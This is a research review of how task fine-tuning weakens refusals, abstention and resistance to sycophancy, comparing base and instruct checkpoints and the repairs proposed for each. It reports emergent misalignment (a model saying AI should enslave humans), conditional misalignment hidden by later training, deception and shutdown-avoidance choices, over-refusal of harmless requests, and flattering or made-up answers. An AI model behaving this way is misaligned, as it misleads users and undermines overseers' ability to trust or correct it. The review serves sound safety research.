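Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that safety-trained models answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for a rise from under 5% to over 40% after LoRA training on harmless data.

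One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually continues the way it opens, whether with "I can't" or with an answer. When every reply in the task data starts with an answer, each example makes the model slightly more likely to start that way, even for harmful prompts. The Olmo 3 experiment with "Okay" showed how much can depend on the opening. If this explanation is right, the model may still be able to recognise harmful requests after tuning, which would help explain why some repairs take so little work.

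Aliev and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning weakened refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. They trained each model with rank-16 LoRA on ordinary datasets, one at a time, and tested the resulting models on 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 520 from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful reply.

| Training data | Llama, BeaverTails | Llama, AdvBench | Qwen, BeaverTails | Qwen, AdvBench |
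|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenHermes, general instructions | 41.0 | 85.6 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 38.6 | 64.0 | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 37.7 | 40.4 | 43.1 | 67.7 |
| ARC, school science | 41.7 | 33.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending | 12.1 | 15.2 | 32.9 | 29.8 |
| NQ-Open, factual questions | 20.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
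| MMLU, exam questions | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 23.0 | 9.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.7 | 5.4 | 15.7 | 3.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 9.7 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| AG News, news topics | 9.0 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning on general instructions did much of the worst damage to refusals, probably because it trains a model to answer any request at length. PIQA was about as bad, perhaps because its questions are about how to do something, as many harmful requests are. The low rates for AG News don't prove that refusals survived, because a model trained to reply with a news topic might answer a harmful request with "Business", which is harmless but isn't a refusal.

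Single figures in this table are unreliable. In another comparison in the same paper, Llama's harmful rate after LoRA training is 8.6% for ARC instead of 41.7%, and 18.6% for BoolQ instead of 9.7%. That comparison covers four datasets and includes full fine-tuning. LoRA gave no protection relative to full fine-tuning there, as the harmful rate averaged 21.8% with LoRA and 14.6% with full fine-tuning.

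*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 2023 work, found smaller increases from higher starting points. On JailbreakBench, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 24.0% of prompts as released, and to between 29.0% and 39.0% after training on one of four tasks. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 25.5% to between 29.5% and 33.0%. Training on AG News increased Llama's harmful answers the most, whereas for Aliev and colleagues it caused some of the smallest increases. The type of task is evidently a poor guide to how many refusals a model will lose.

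Neither team tuned a base checkpoint. The Chinese experiment by Huang and colleagues is still the clearest comparison of the two starting points. Its tuned chat model was much safer than its tuned base model. But the experiment used Llama 2's base, which is old, and a recent Qwen base that already refuses almost every direct request might do much better.

### What published fine-tunes look like

Han and Takahashi examined models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 listed derivatives of four small models and used a keyword filter to cut these to about 1,300. They then used a language model to score how well each was documented, and chose by hand from the best-documented ones. They tested fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and a few fine-tunes of two larger models.

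The sample is far from random. It favours careful publishers, but it also deliberately includes models whose makers had trained them on harmful data or weakened their refusals. The eight Llama "fine-tunes" also include the untouched base checkpoint. Han and Takahashi report that, on average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower than the instruct model on refusing harmful requests and 4.8 points lower for cyberattacks. Without the base checkpoint, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points.

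Most of the remaining loss on harmful requests comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO. Its scores are close to the base model's in all four areas, which would be consistent with its maker having started from the base, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that. Two of the seven models became much better at declining cyberattack requests.

The four Qwen fine-tunes had a different problem, which was that they answered harmless requests 20.1 points less often than the original on average, while declining harmful ones slightly more often. One of them, which its maker had trained to call software functions, declined harmful requests 18.5 points more often and answered harmless ones 29.7 points less often. It may just have become worse at answering in ordinary language, which would have looked like an improvement in a test that used only harmful requests.

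The labels behind these scores are also noisy. Three language models judged each reply, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Choosing at random between two labels would have produced 25% agreement, although the judges sometimes seem to have had more than two labels. Han and Takahashi found that using one judge instead of the majority could turn a gain in safety into a loss, so differences of a few points mean little.

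### Repairing a tuned model

Some repairs use a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi extract this direction from the instruct model and use it to make a small weight change called the Safety Direction Adapter. In their main version, the change amplifies a layer's output along this direction by 20% in small models and 40% in larger ones. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics card for the small models, and the same change can then be added to any fine-tune of that model.

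The table shows the average fine-tune before and after the repair.

| Fine-tunes of | Harmful requests declined | Cyberattack requests declined | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
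| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The repaired models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the increase in harmless refusals was greatest for the largest model. On the Llama 3.2 fine-tunes, an older method called RESTA, which adds a weight difference meant to represent safety training, raised refusals of harmful requests by 5.9 points and answers to harmless ones by 1.6 points. A deployer already troubled by false refusals might prefer RESTA.

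A tuned base could probably use the adapter too, as long as an instruct version exists to supply the direction, but Han and Takahashi give no separate result for a base tuned on a task. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding the chat model's direction to the base models raised their refusal rate to over 88%. Adding a base model's direction to the instruct model seems to work less well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that it has only a limited effect because post-training changes the refusal direction.

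HyperSafe adds a small side network to the tuned model without changing the model's weights. The side network uses the model's activations on each prompt to classify the prompt as harmful or not. The system refuses harmful prompts, and the tuned model answers the rest as usual. A second network generates the side network from the tuned model's activations on about 50 sample prompts, so the deployer doesn't have to train one for every new model. The side network adds 3–4% to the number of parameters.

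Harmful replies fell below 1% for every dataset in the table above. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen, but Llama lost about 3.5 points on both AG News and Dolly. Since prompts that pass the check go to an unchanged model, the system must have refused some ordinary task prompts. A different method, brief training on one safety example, also cut Llama's harmful replies on BeaverTails from 22.4% to 0.7%, but its accuracy on ARC fell from 86.6% to 18.8%.

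In principle, HyperSafe suits fine-tuned base models because it doesn't rely on the model's own refusals. But Aliev and colleagues trained the generating network only on fine-tuned instruct models, so a deployer starting from a base model would probably have to train a new generating network.

ASCENT works during task training instead of afterwards. It uses a safety judge, Llama Guard 3, to estimate how each weight affects the safety of replies to harmful prompts. Every 16 steps it moves the weights in the direction that should improve safety most. In between, it checks each task update against the main safety directions it has found. If an update has a component c along one of these directions, the method replaces it with

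c, if c ≥ 0

c / (1 + λw²), if c < 0

where w is the importance of the direction and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λw² = 3, for example, a component that would reduce safety shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one that would improve safety stays as it is.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, ASCENT | Qwen3-30B, ordinary tuning | Qwen3-30B, ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
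| Dialogue summaries | 34.5 | 9.0 | 31.0 | 11.5 |
| News topics | 39.0 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 10.0 |
| School mathematics | 29.0 | 9.5 | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| Science questions | 31.5 | 5.5 | 33.0 | 2.5 |

These are percentages of JailbreakBench prompts that got a harmful answer. All the ASCENT rates are well below those of the released models, and task scores were slightly higher than with ordinary tuning. None of the four rival methods that Qi and colleagues tested brought the rate below that of the released model. ASCENT in effect adds safety training, whereas its rivals mainly try to preserve the safety training a model already has. The main results don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the low rates may be partly due to the model refusing too much. ASCENT doesn't seem to require a model that already refuses harmful requests, but the tests covered only instruct models.

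### Safety examples, prompts and outside filters

The simplest defence is to mix harmful requests with good refusals into the task data. This works from either a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and a deployer who starts from a base model that rarely refuses will almost certainly need it. Thomson's developers recovered most of their model's lost safety score partly in this way. But too many refusals in the data can make a model refuse ordinary questions. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training only on safety examples raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% in a 3-billion-parameter model. A control run barely changed these rates, so the safety examples caused the increase, not LoRA training in general.

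The mix should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Training order also matters. A deployer who teaches a base model to refuse and then trains it on the task has the same problem as one who fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model, because in both cases the last stage contains no refusals. Putting the safety examples in that last stage is safer.

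Deployers can also start every conversation with a safety prompt, a short instruction to decline harmful requests. Based on tests with chat models, Lyu and colleagues suggested in 2024 leaving this prompt out during task training and adding it only at deployment, because a model trained with the prompt learns to answer everything even when the prompt is present. The Pythia result suggests that a prompt can also make a base model refuse more, but many of those refusals were incoherent, and it isn't known how well the effect survives task training.

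An outside filter works with either a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint because it doesn't depend on the tuned weights. Aliev and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, 6.7% in HEx-PHI and 53.6% in BeaverTails. They trained their own method, HyperSafe, on BeaverTails, so the comparison on that set favours HyperSafe.

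A prompt that gets past the filter still has to get a harmful answer from the model. The fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful replies to 23.3% of AdvBench prompts on average. If the filter and the model failed independently, only about 1.5% of prompts would get past both. The same prompts probably tend to get past both, so the true figure would be higher. The filter also has to process every request, which adds cost and delay, and it can block legitimate work.

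### When the model refuses too much

Some deployers prefer a base checkpoint because their users have good reasons to ask alarming questions. A nurse may need to know how much paracetamol is fatal, a prosecutor may want a summary of a violent assault, and a security analyst may ask how a virus avoids detection. Tone can also trigger trained refusals. For example, a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B refused one user's request to list the names in a short insulting text.

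Instruct models of several sizes often fail to answer harmless requests that sound risky. Of the 750 harmless security prompts in Han and Takahashi's tests, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered 27.4%, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 35.1% and Qwen3.5 27B 44.6%. The labels are noisy, but these rates are still low for an assistant in a hospital or a security team.

However, there is little evidence that starting from a base model solves this. The Llama 3.2 1B base model answered only 3.5 percentage points more of these requests than its instruct version, while refusing 17.5 points fewer of the harmful ones. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, base and chat models both refused 3% of ordinary harmless requests. A base model that has learned from assistant transcripts may have learned their excessive caution too. There seem to be no published tests that fine-tune both base and instruct models on medical or legal data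 and then compare false refusals.

Training on the right examples may help more than changing the starting checkpoint. Compared with the instruct model, CyberXP_Agent, one of the published Llama fine-tunes, answered more of the harmless requests (by 10.3 percentage points) and declined more of the cyberattack requests (by 16.2 points). Its knowledge score fell by almost 10 points, but it shows that a model can become more useful to security staff without becoming more likely to help attackers. A hospital could likewise include questions about overdoses and poisons in its training data, with the answers a pharmacist would give.

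### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Some narrow datasets cause a different kind of harm, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked eight open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and training on secure code didn't produce the effect.

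These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem. Models trained to accept harmful requests didn't show the same broadly malicious behavior. Ordinary, correct task data are unlikely to cause this behavior. A deployer whose data contain bad medical advice or insecure code has more reason to worry, since other teams have produced the effect with such data.

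Betley and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on the same insecure code, to see whether the effect depended on post-training. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application that the model had to complete. In this setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the instruct model did after the same training, while a base model trained on secure code rarely gave them.

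Emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training, so starting from a base model doesn't avoid it. The base model's higher rate of misalignment is less certain, because when an answer is code, it is hard to tell broad malice from the insecure coding the model had just learned. One reply made a web page display "join my cult", which could be either. Betley and colleagues used a stricter filter for coherence and checked the remaining answers by hand, but they tested only one pair of models.

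Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found another link to pretraining. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers to the test questions would be after narrow training from its activations on those questions beforehand. This worked with activations from both the pretrained and the instruct models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why the behaviour spreads beyond the training task. A model can learn to misbehave only on that task, but the general form of the behaviour is more stable and more efficient.

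Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because in their runs coding skill kept improving while misalignment grew. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and that the usual tests can count lost ability as misalignment.

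Later training can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. In standard tests, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code data, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A deployer who tunes a base model on flawed data and then redoes post-training follows the same order, and should test the result with prompts that resemble the task data.

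### Safety training during pretraining

Some researchers now try to make the base model safer, so that refusals survive later training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same web data. All the models then received the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, followed by ordinary training on GSM8K. The table shows how often they answered harmful requests after the GSM8K training.

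| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus harmful pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |

All the models looked similarly safe before the GSM8K training. Differences appeared only after this harmless task data had weakened their refusals, so this is one of the few experiments to show that the choice of base affects how well refusals last. Removing harmful pages altogether made the result worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise what it should refuse.

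Maini and colleagues lowered the rate further, to 8.4%, by inserting a warning token into harmful pretraining text. When the finished model writes a reply, a search procedure drops continuations that make this token likely. Adding the token only during instruction tuning worked much less well, and the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the GSM8K stage, so a deployer who starts from an ordinary base model can't easily get the same benefit later.

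The timing within pretraining also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares introducing the same kinds of data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% was among the best choices for the base model, the instruct model and the model after GSM8K training. Starting earlier also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

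It is less clear whether safety pretraining causes false refusals. Maini and colleagues saw no increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples of their model refusing to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespeare's style and to design an advertisement for nappies. The paper also presents a method in which the model regularly reflects on safety during pretraining. In one test, this method reduced the rate at which base models completed harmful text from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant reduced it to 1.01%. The ordinary base model in *Safety Pretraining* scored 44% on a similar test, so results from different teams aren't directly comparable.

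*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied how models behave when they could gain by acting badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, at about 1% of the text, reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

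Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a deployer who already plans continued pretraining might do something similar. This would not replace refusal training, though. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two actions, not refusals, and post-training on ordinary safety data made the model with the added documents choose badly slightly more often. They suspect this happened because the safety data were mostly about refusing misuse and hardly touched on deception or power-seeking.

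## Does the specialized model still admit what it does not know?

Some harmless questions also call for something other than an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a good assistant asks for it. Abstention means holding back an answer because the model lacks a fact or because the question has no answer. Factual accuracy measures how often the answers a model does give are right. Sycophancy is another failure, in which a model gives up a correct answer or flatters the user to agree with what the user believes.

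No published study seems to have tuned the base and instruct versions of one model on the same data and compared how often they abstain or give in to the user. The available evidence comes from studies that each start from only one type of checkpoint.

### How accuracy hides the loss

Suppose a company tests its help-desk model on 1,000 questions, 200 of which can't be answered because a detail is missing or the product doesn't exist.

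| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 560 | 600 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 200 | 200 |
| Answerable, declined | 40 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 120 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, made-up answer | 80 | 190 |

Accuracy on the 800 answerable questions rises from 70% to 75%. Many test sets contain only questions like these, so the company would think the tuning had worked. But customers now get 390 false answers instead of 280.

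Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, falls from 60% to 5%. Precision, the share of its declines that are justified, rises from 75% to 100%, but only because the model hardly ever declines, so precision alone would be as misleading as accuracy.

### What post-training adds

The base model already has most of the factual knowledge, though this shows only when it is prompted with examples. Whether it declines to answer when it should depends more on post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base with the Tülu 3 checkpoints built on it, one from each stage of post-training. SFT and preference training mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. But the post-trained models declined less often than the base on questions whose accompanying text lacks a key detail, such as math problems with the numbers removed.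 The sharpest drop came during SFT, perhaps because the training data contain few such questions.

Olmo 3 learned to decline requests mostly during preference training. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. The SFT checkpoint declined 9 times, the checkpoint after preference training (DPO) 200 times and the final model 229 times. In the biographies they did write, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%. A deployer who gives a base model only SFT may therefore miss the stage that made the official model decline more often.

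Adding examples of abstention to the prompt is an imprecise substitute. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) describes adding one unanswerable example to the prompts of 13 models, which together then declined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored nearly as well on average as their answers to the rest (0.70 versus 0.75), so the models weren't clearly dropping their worst answers.

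### Why tuning removes it

Harmless task data weaken abstention much as they weaken refusals. If every example contains a confident answer, "I don't know" becomes less likely.

The content of the training answers can also do damage. Suppose the data include a question about where the small town of Benedict is, with the answer "Hubbard County". A model that never learned this fact can lower its loss on that example only by naming a county without any basis, and it may learn to do the same on other questions.

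Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model short factual questions, repeating each with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the facts into four groups: those where the most likely answer was always right, those where it was sometimes right, those where only a random sample was ever right, and those where the model was never right. They fine-tuned the base model on equally large sets from each group. The table shows accuracy at the best point in training, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and after 50 passes.

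| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known ones wrong. Over mixed datasets, a simple formula described test accuracy fairly well:

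accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6, and a model that has learned both halves would score about 36.4. Models learn the unknown facts more slowly, so stopping early avoids most of the harm.

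Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

A later study by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, gives a different explanation. They reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, whose scores on known facts fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have done similar harm in both cases, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts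 about similar things.

That is good evidence about lost facts. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because the experiment didn't count how often the model declined to answer. Both explanations could be true, since interference could make the model lose facts while constant answering makes it lose the habit of declining.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and penalized changes from that copy's next-token probabilities during later training. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones. That method would suit a deployer who wants the model to learn only the format. LoRA did little to protect the old facts.

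### Does the signal survive?

A tuned model that answers every question might still have an internal signal that it shouldn't. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions rest on false premises. The model abstained substantially less during tuning, but abstention rebounded after only 60 updates on data containing "I don't know" answers, which suggests that the model had little to relearn.

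They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. The probes worked well at every layer of the tuned model. Probes trained on the model before tuning also worked on the tuned one without adjustment, so tuning had barely changed the relevant pattern. This is strong evidence that some signal survives, but questions with false premises often sound odd, and the probes may be detecting that oddness. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can detect when it has never learned the price of a particular drug.

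Their repair finds neurons that matter for abstention but little for the task, resets them to their pre-tuning values, and then corrects for the mismatch with the rest of the network. It needs 256 examples and takes about four minutes. The table gives averages over five abstention tests. F1 measures how well the model identifies unanswerable questions, and the gap is how much more often it declines those than answerable ones.

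| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | F1 | Gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Then trained on "I don't know" data | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| Repaired by resetting neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

Shi and colleagues report an overall recovery of 33.25% of the compromised honesty. This figure may be a gain relative to the tuned model's score rather than a share of the honesty lost. In the table, F1 rises 40% above its tuned value, and after tuning on medical questions it rises 28%.

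A model can also get a high F1 score by declining too many questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 67. On FalseQA, the repair raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.3, but the gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6. If half of the FalseQA questions are unanswerable, those scores mean that the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 50% to 89%, while the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 26% to 71%. The average gap grew, so the repair helped overall, but a company that used it would have to check for unnecessary "I don't know" replies.

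Mixing "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA data worked worse. By the same calculation, this model declined about 97% of FalseQA's answerable questions, although its HotpotQA accuracy hardly changed. It had apparently learned to answer questions that looked like HotpotQA and decline the others. The training data therefore needs abstention examples that closely resemble the task questions, along with answerable questions of the same kind.

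A deployer can instead read the signal directly. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B with a counterpart of the refusal direction, computed from passages that contained the answer to a question and passages that didn't. The system abstains when a new passage scores low along this direction. Accuracy in deciding whether to answer fell by less than 3 percentage points when the direction was applied to another dataset. When the same judgement was trained into LoRA weights, accuracy fell by 22 points on a new dataset and was lower than when the model was asked whether the passage was sufficient.

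### Building abstention data for a base checkpoint

Shi's repair needs an earlier checkpoint that already abstains, and a base model may not. A deployer who starts from a base model has to supply examples of justified abstention, chosen by testing what that model knows. *KARL* (2026) points out that such abstention labels don't carry over from one model to another. After continued pretraining on domain text, the deployer should repeat the test, since the model may have learned some of the missing facts.

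In the simplest version, the deployer asks the base model each training question several times, with worked examples in the prompt, and replaces the training answer with "I don't know" if the model never answers correctly. Relabeling facts that the model gets right only some of the time would be a mistake, because these were the most useful training data in the PaLM experiment.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this relabelling on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. The model trained on the original answers replied to every test question and got 43.0% right at its best point. With the new labels, it replied to 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36.3% of all questions correctly and 22.4% incorrectly, compared with 43.0% and 57.0% before. Per 100 questions, relabelling led to about 7 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, a trade-off that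 would probably be acceptable in a hospital but might not be in a quiz app. Long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason this works. A fine-tuned model responds to an unfamiliar question by imitating the replies it saw for unfamiliar training examples, whether those were invented-looking specifics or "I don't know".

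Longer answers mix known and unknown facts, so relabelling a whole answer would waste many known facts. Becker and colleagues split 3,468 model-written training answers into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. They sampled two replies per question from the base model and kept a claim if at least two questions produced it and no more than two produced a contradiction. Another model then rewrote the answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. The Qwen3-4B base model recalled 79% of the factual claims.

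| Qwen3-4B | Biographies declined, of 500 | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary SFT | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Base, SFT on rewritten answers | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |
| Official instruct model | 243 | 60.5% | 6,100 |

After training on the rewritten data, the base model declined about as often as the official model, but its biographies contained less than half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues don't treat the official model as a controlled comparison, because Alibaba trained it on different data and in more stages. The rewriting also caused some misplaced refusals. On IFEval, the retrained model declined 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

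Their most useful experiment kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed at 302 and changed only the facts in the other 1,777 answers. When the base model had already learned all of those facts, the tuned model declined to write 214 biographies. It declined 13 when the base model had learned half of them, and 4 when it had learned none. The answers differed somewhat in length, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A few hundred examples of "I don't know" may have little effect if the rest of the data train the model to state facts it never learned.

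The abstention examples can be a small part of the data if the deployer chooses them well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated which training examples most influenced abstention in four small models, then rewrote the answers in the most influential 2.5% of the data. Rewriting them as abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as direct answers had the opposite effect. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect, and deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect.

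Too much abstention training makes a model much less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports tests of instruct models that other teams had tuned to abstain. In the 7-billion-parameter Trust-Align model, correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. At that rate, about 458 of the 800 customers with answerable questions in the help-desk test above would get no answer. When the model did answer, it was no more accurate than the original model, so abstaining more often hadn't removed its worst answers.

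Testing the base model's knowledge only shows which facts it lacks. The deployer also has to write questions with false premises or missing details, and pair them with corrected or complete versions that the model should answer. In some examples, the model should ask for the missing detail instead of saying "I don't know", as a vet's assistant would ask for a dog's weight if the owner left it out.

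### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy comes from more than one stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions, including the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some prompts contained a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already moved towards the suggested option.

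Whether a suggestion changes the model's answer depends on how much more probability the model gave that answer than the suggested one. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, the right option's lead is log(0.60/0.20), or 1.1. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the lead is 4.6. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 overturns only the first answer. Post-training made these leads larger, so the released models often changed their answers less, even though the suggestion reduced the leads by just as much.

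The pattern reversed in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models changed more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the most confidence. In the Tülu 3 series, the SFT checkpoint changed its correct answers most often.

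*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found base models much more pliable. The table averages its results for SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

| Percentage of sycophantic replies | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 92.9 |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

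The two studies applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly strong rebuttals, ending with citations, and had another model judge free-form replies. Both results are consistent with a base model that resists bare doubt but yields to an apparent argument. Either way, starting from a base model does not protect against sycophancy, because the instruction tuning that makes the model usable can also make it sycophantic. In all three model families, the datasets that most strongly activated an internal direction for sycophancy were SFT datasets, the kind a deployer would use to tune a base model.

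There is little evidence from specialized models other than Thomson, which apparently got worse at resisting users who relied on an overruled court decision. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which is not specific to one domain, describes reinforcement learning that rewarded or penalized 20 randomly chosen values. Rewarding "clinical precision" produced less sycophancy than penalizing it, while rewarding "self-expression" produced more. The values a deployer rewards can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy.

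*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple way to train models against deferring to users: add a user's opinion to existing questions at random, so that the opinion is unrelated to the right answer. The developers of a tax adviser could do this with their own data by adding "I think this is deductible" to questions where it is and questions where it isn't. Since post-trained models give in most readily after they have answered, some examples should include another turn where the user objects without a reason and the model keeps its answer. In other examples, the user should point out a real error, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore corrections.

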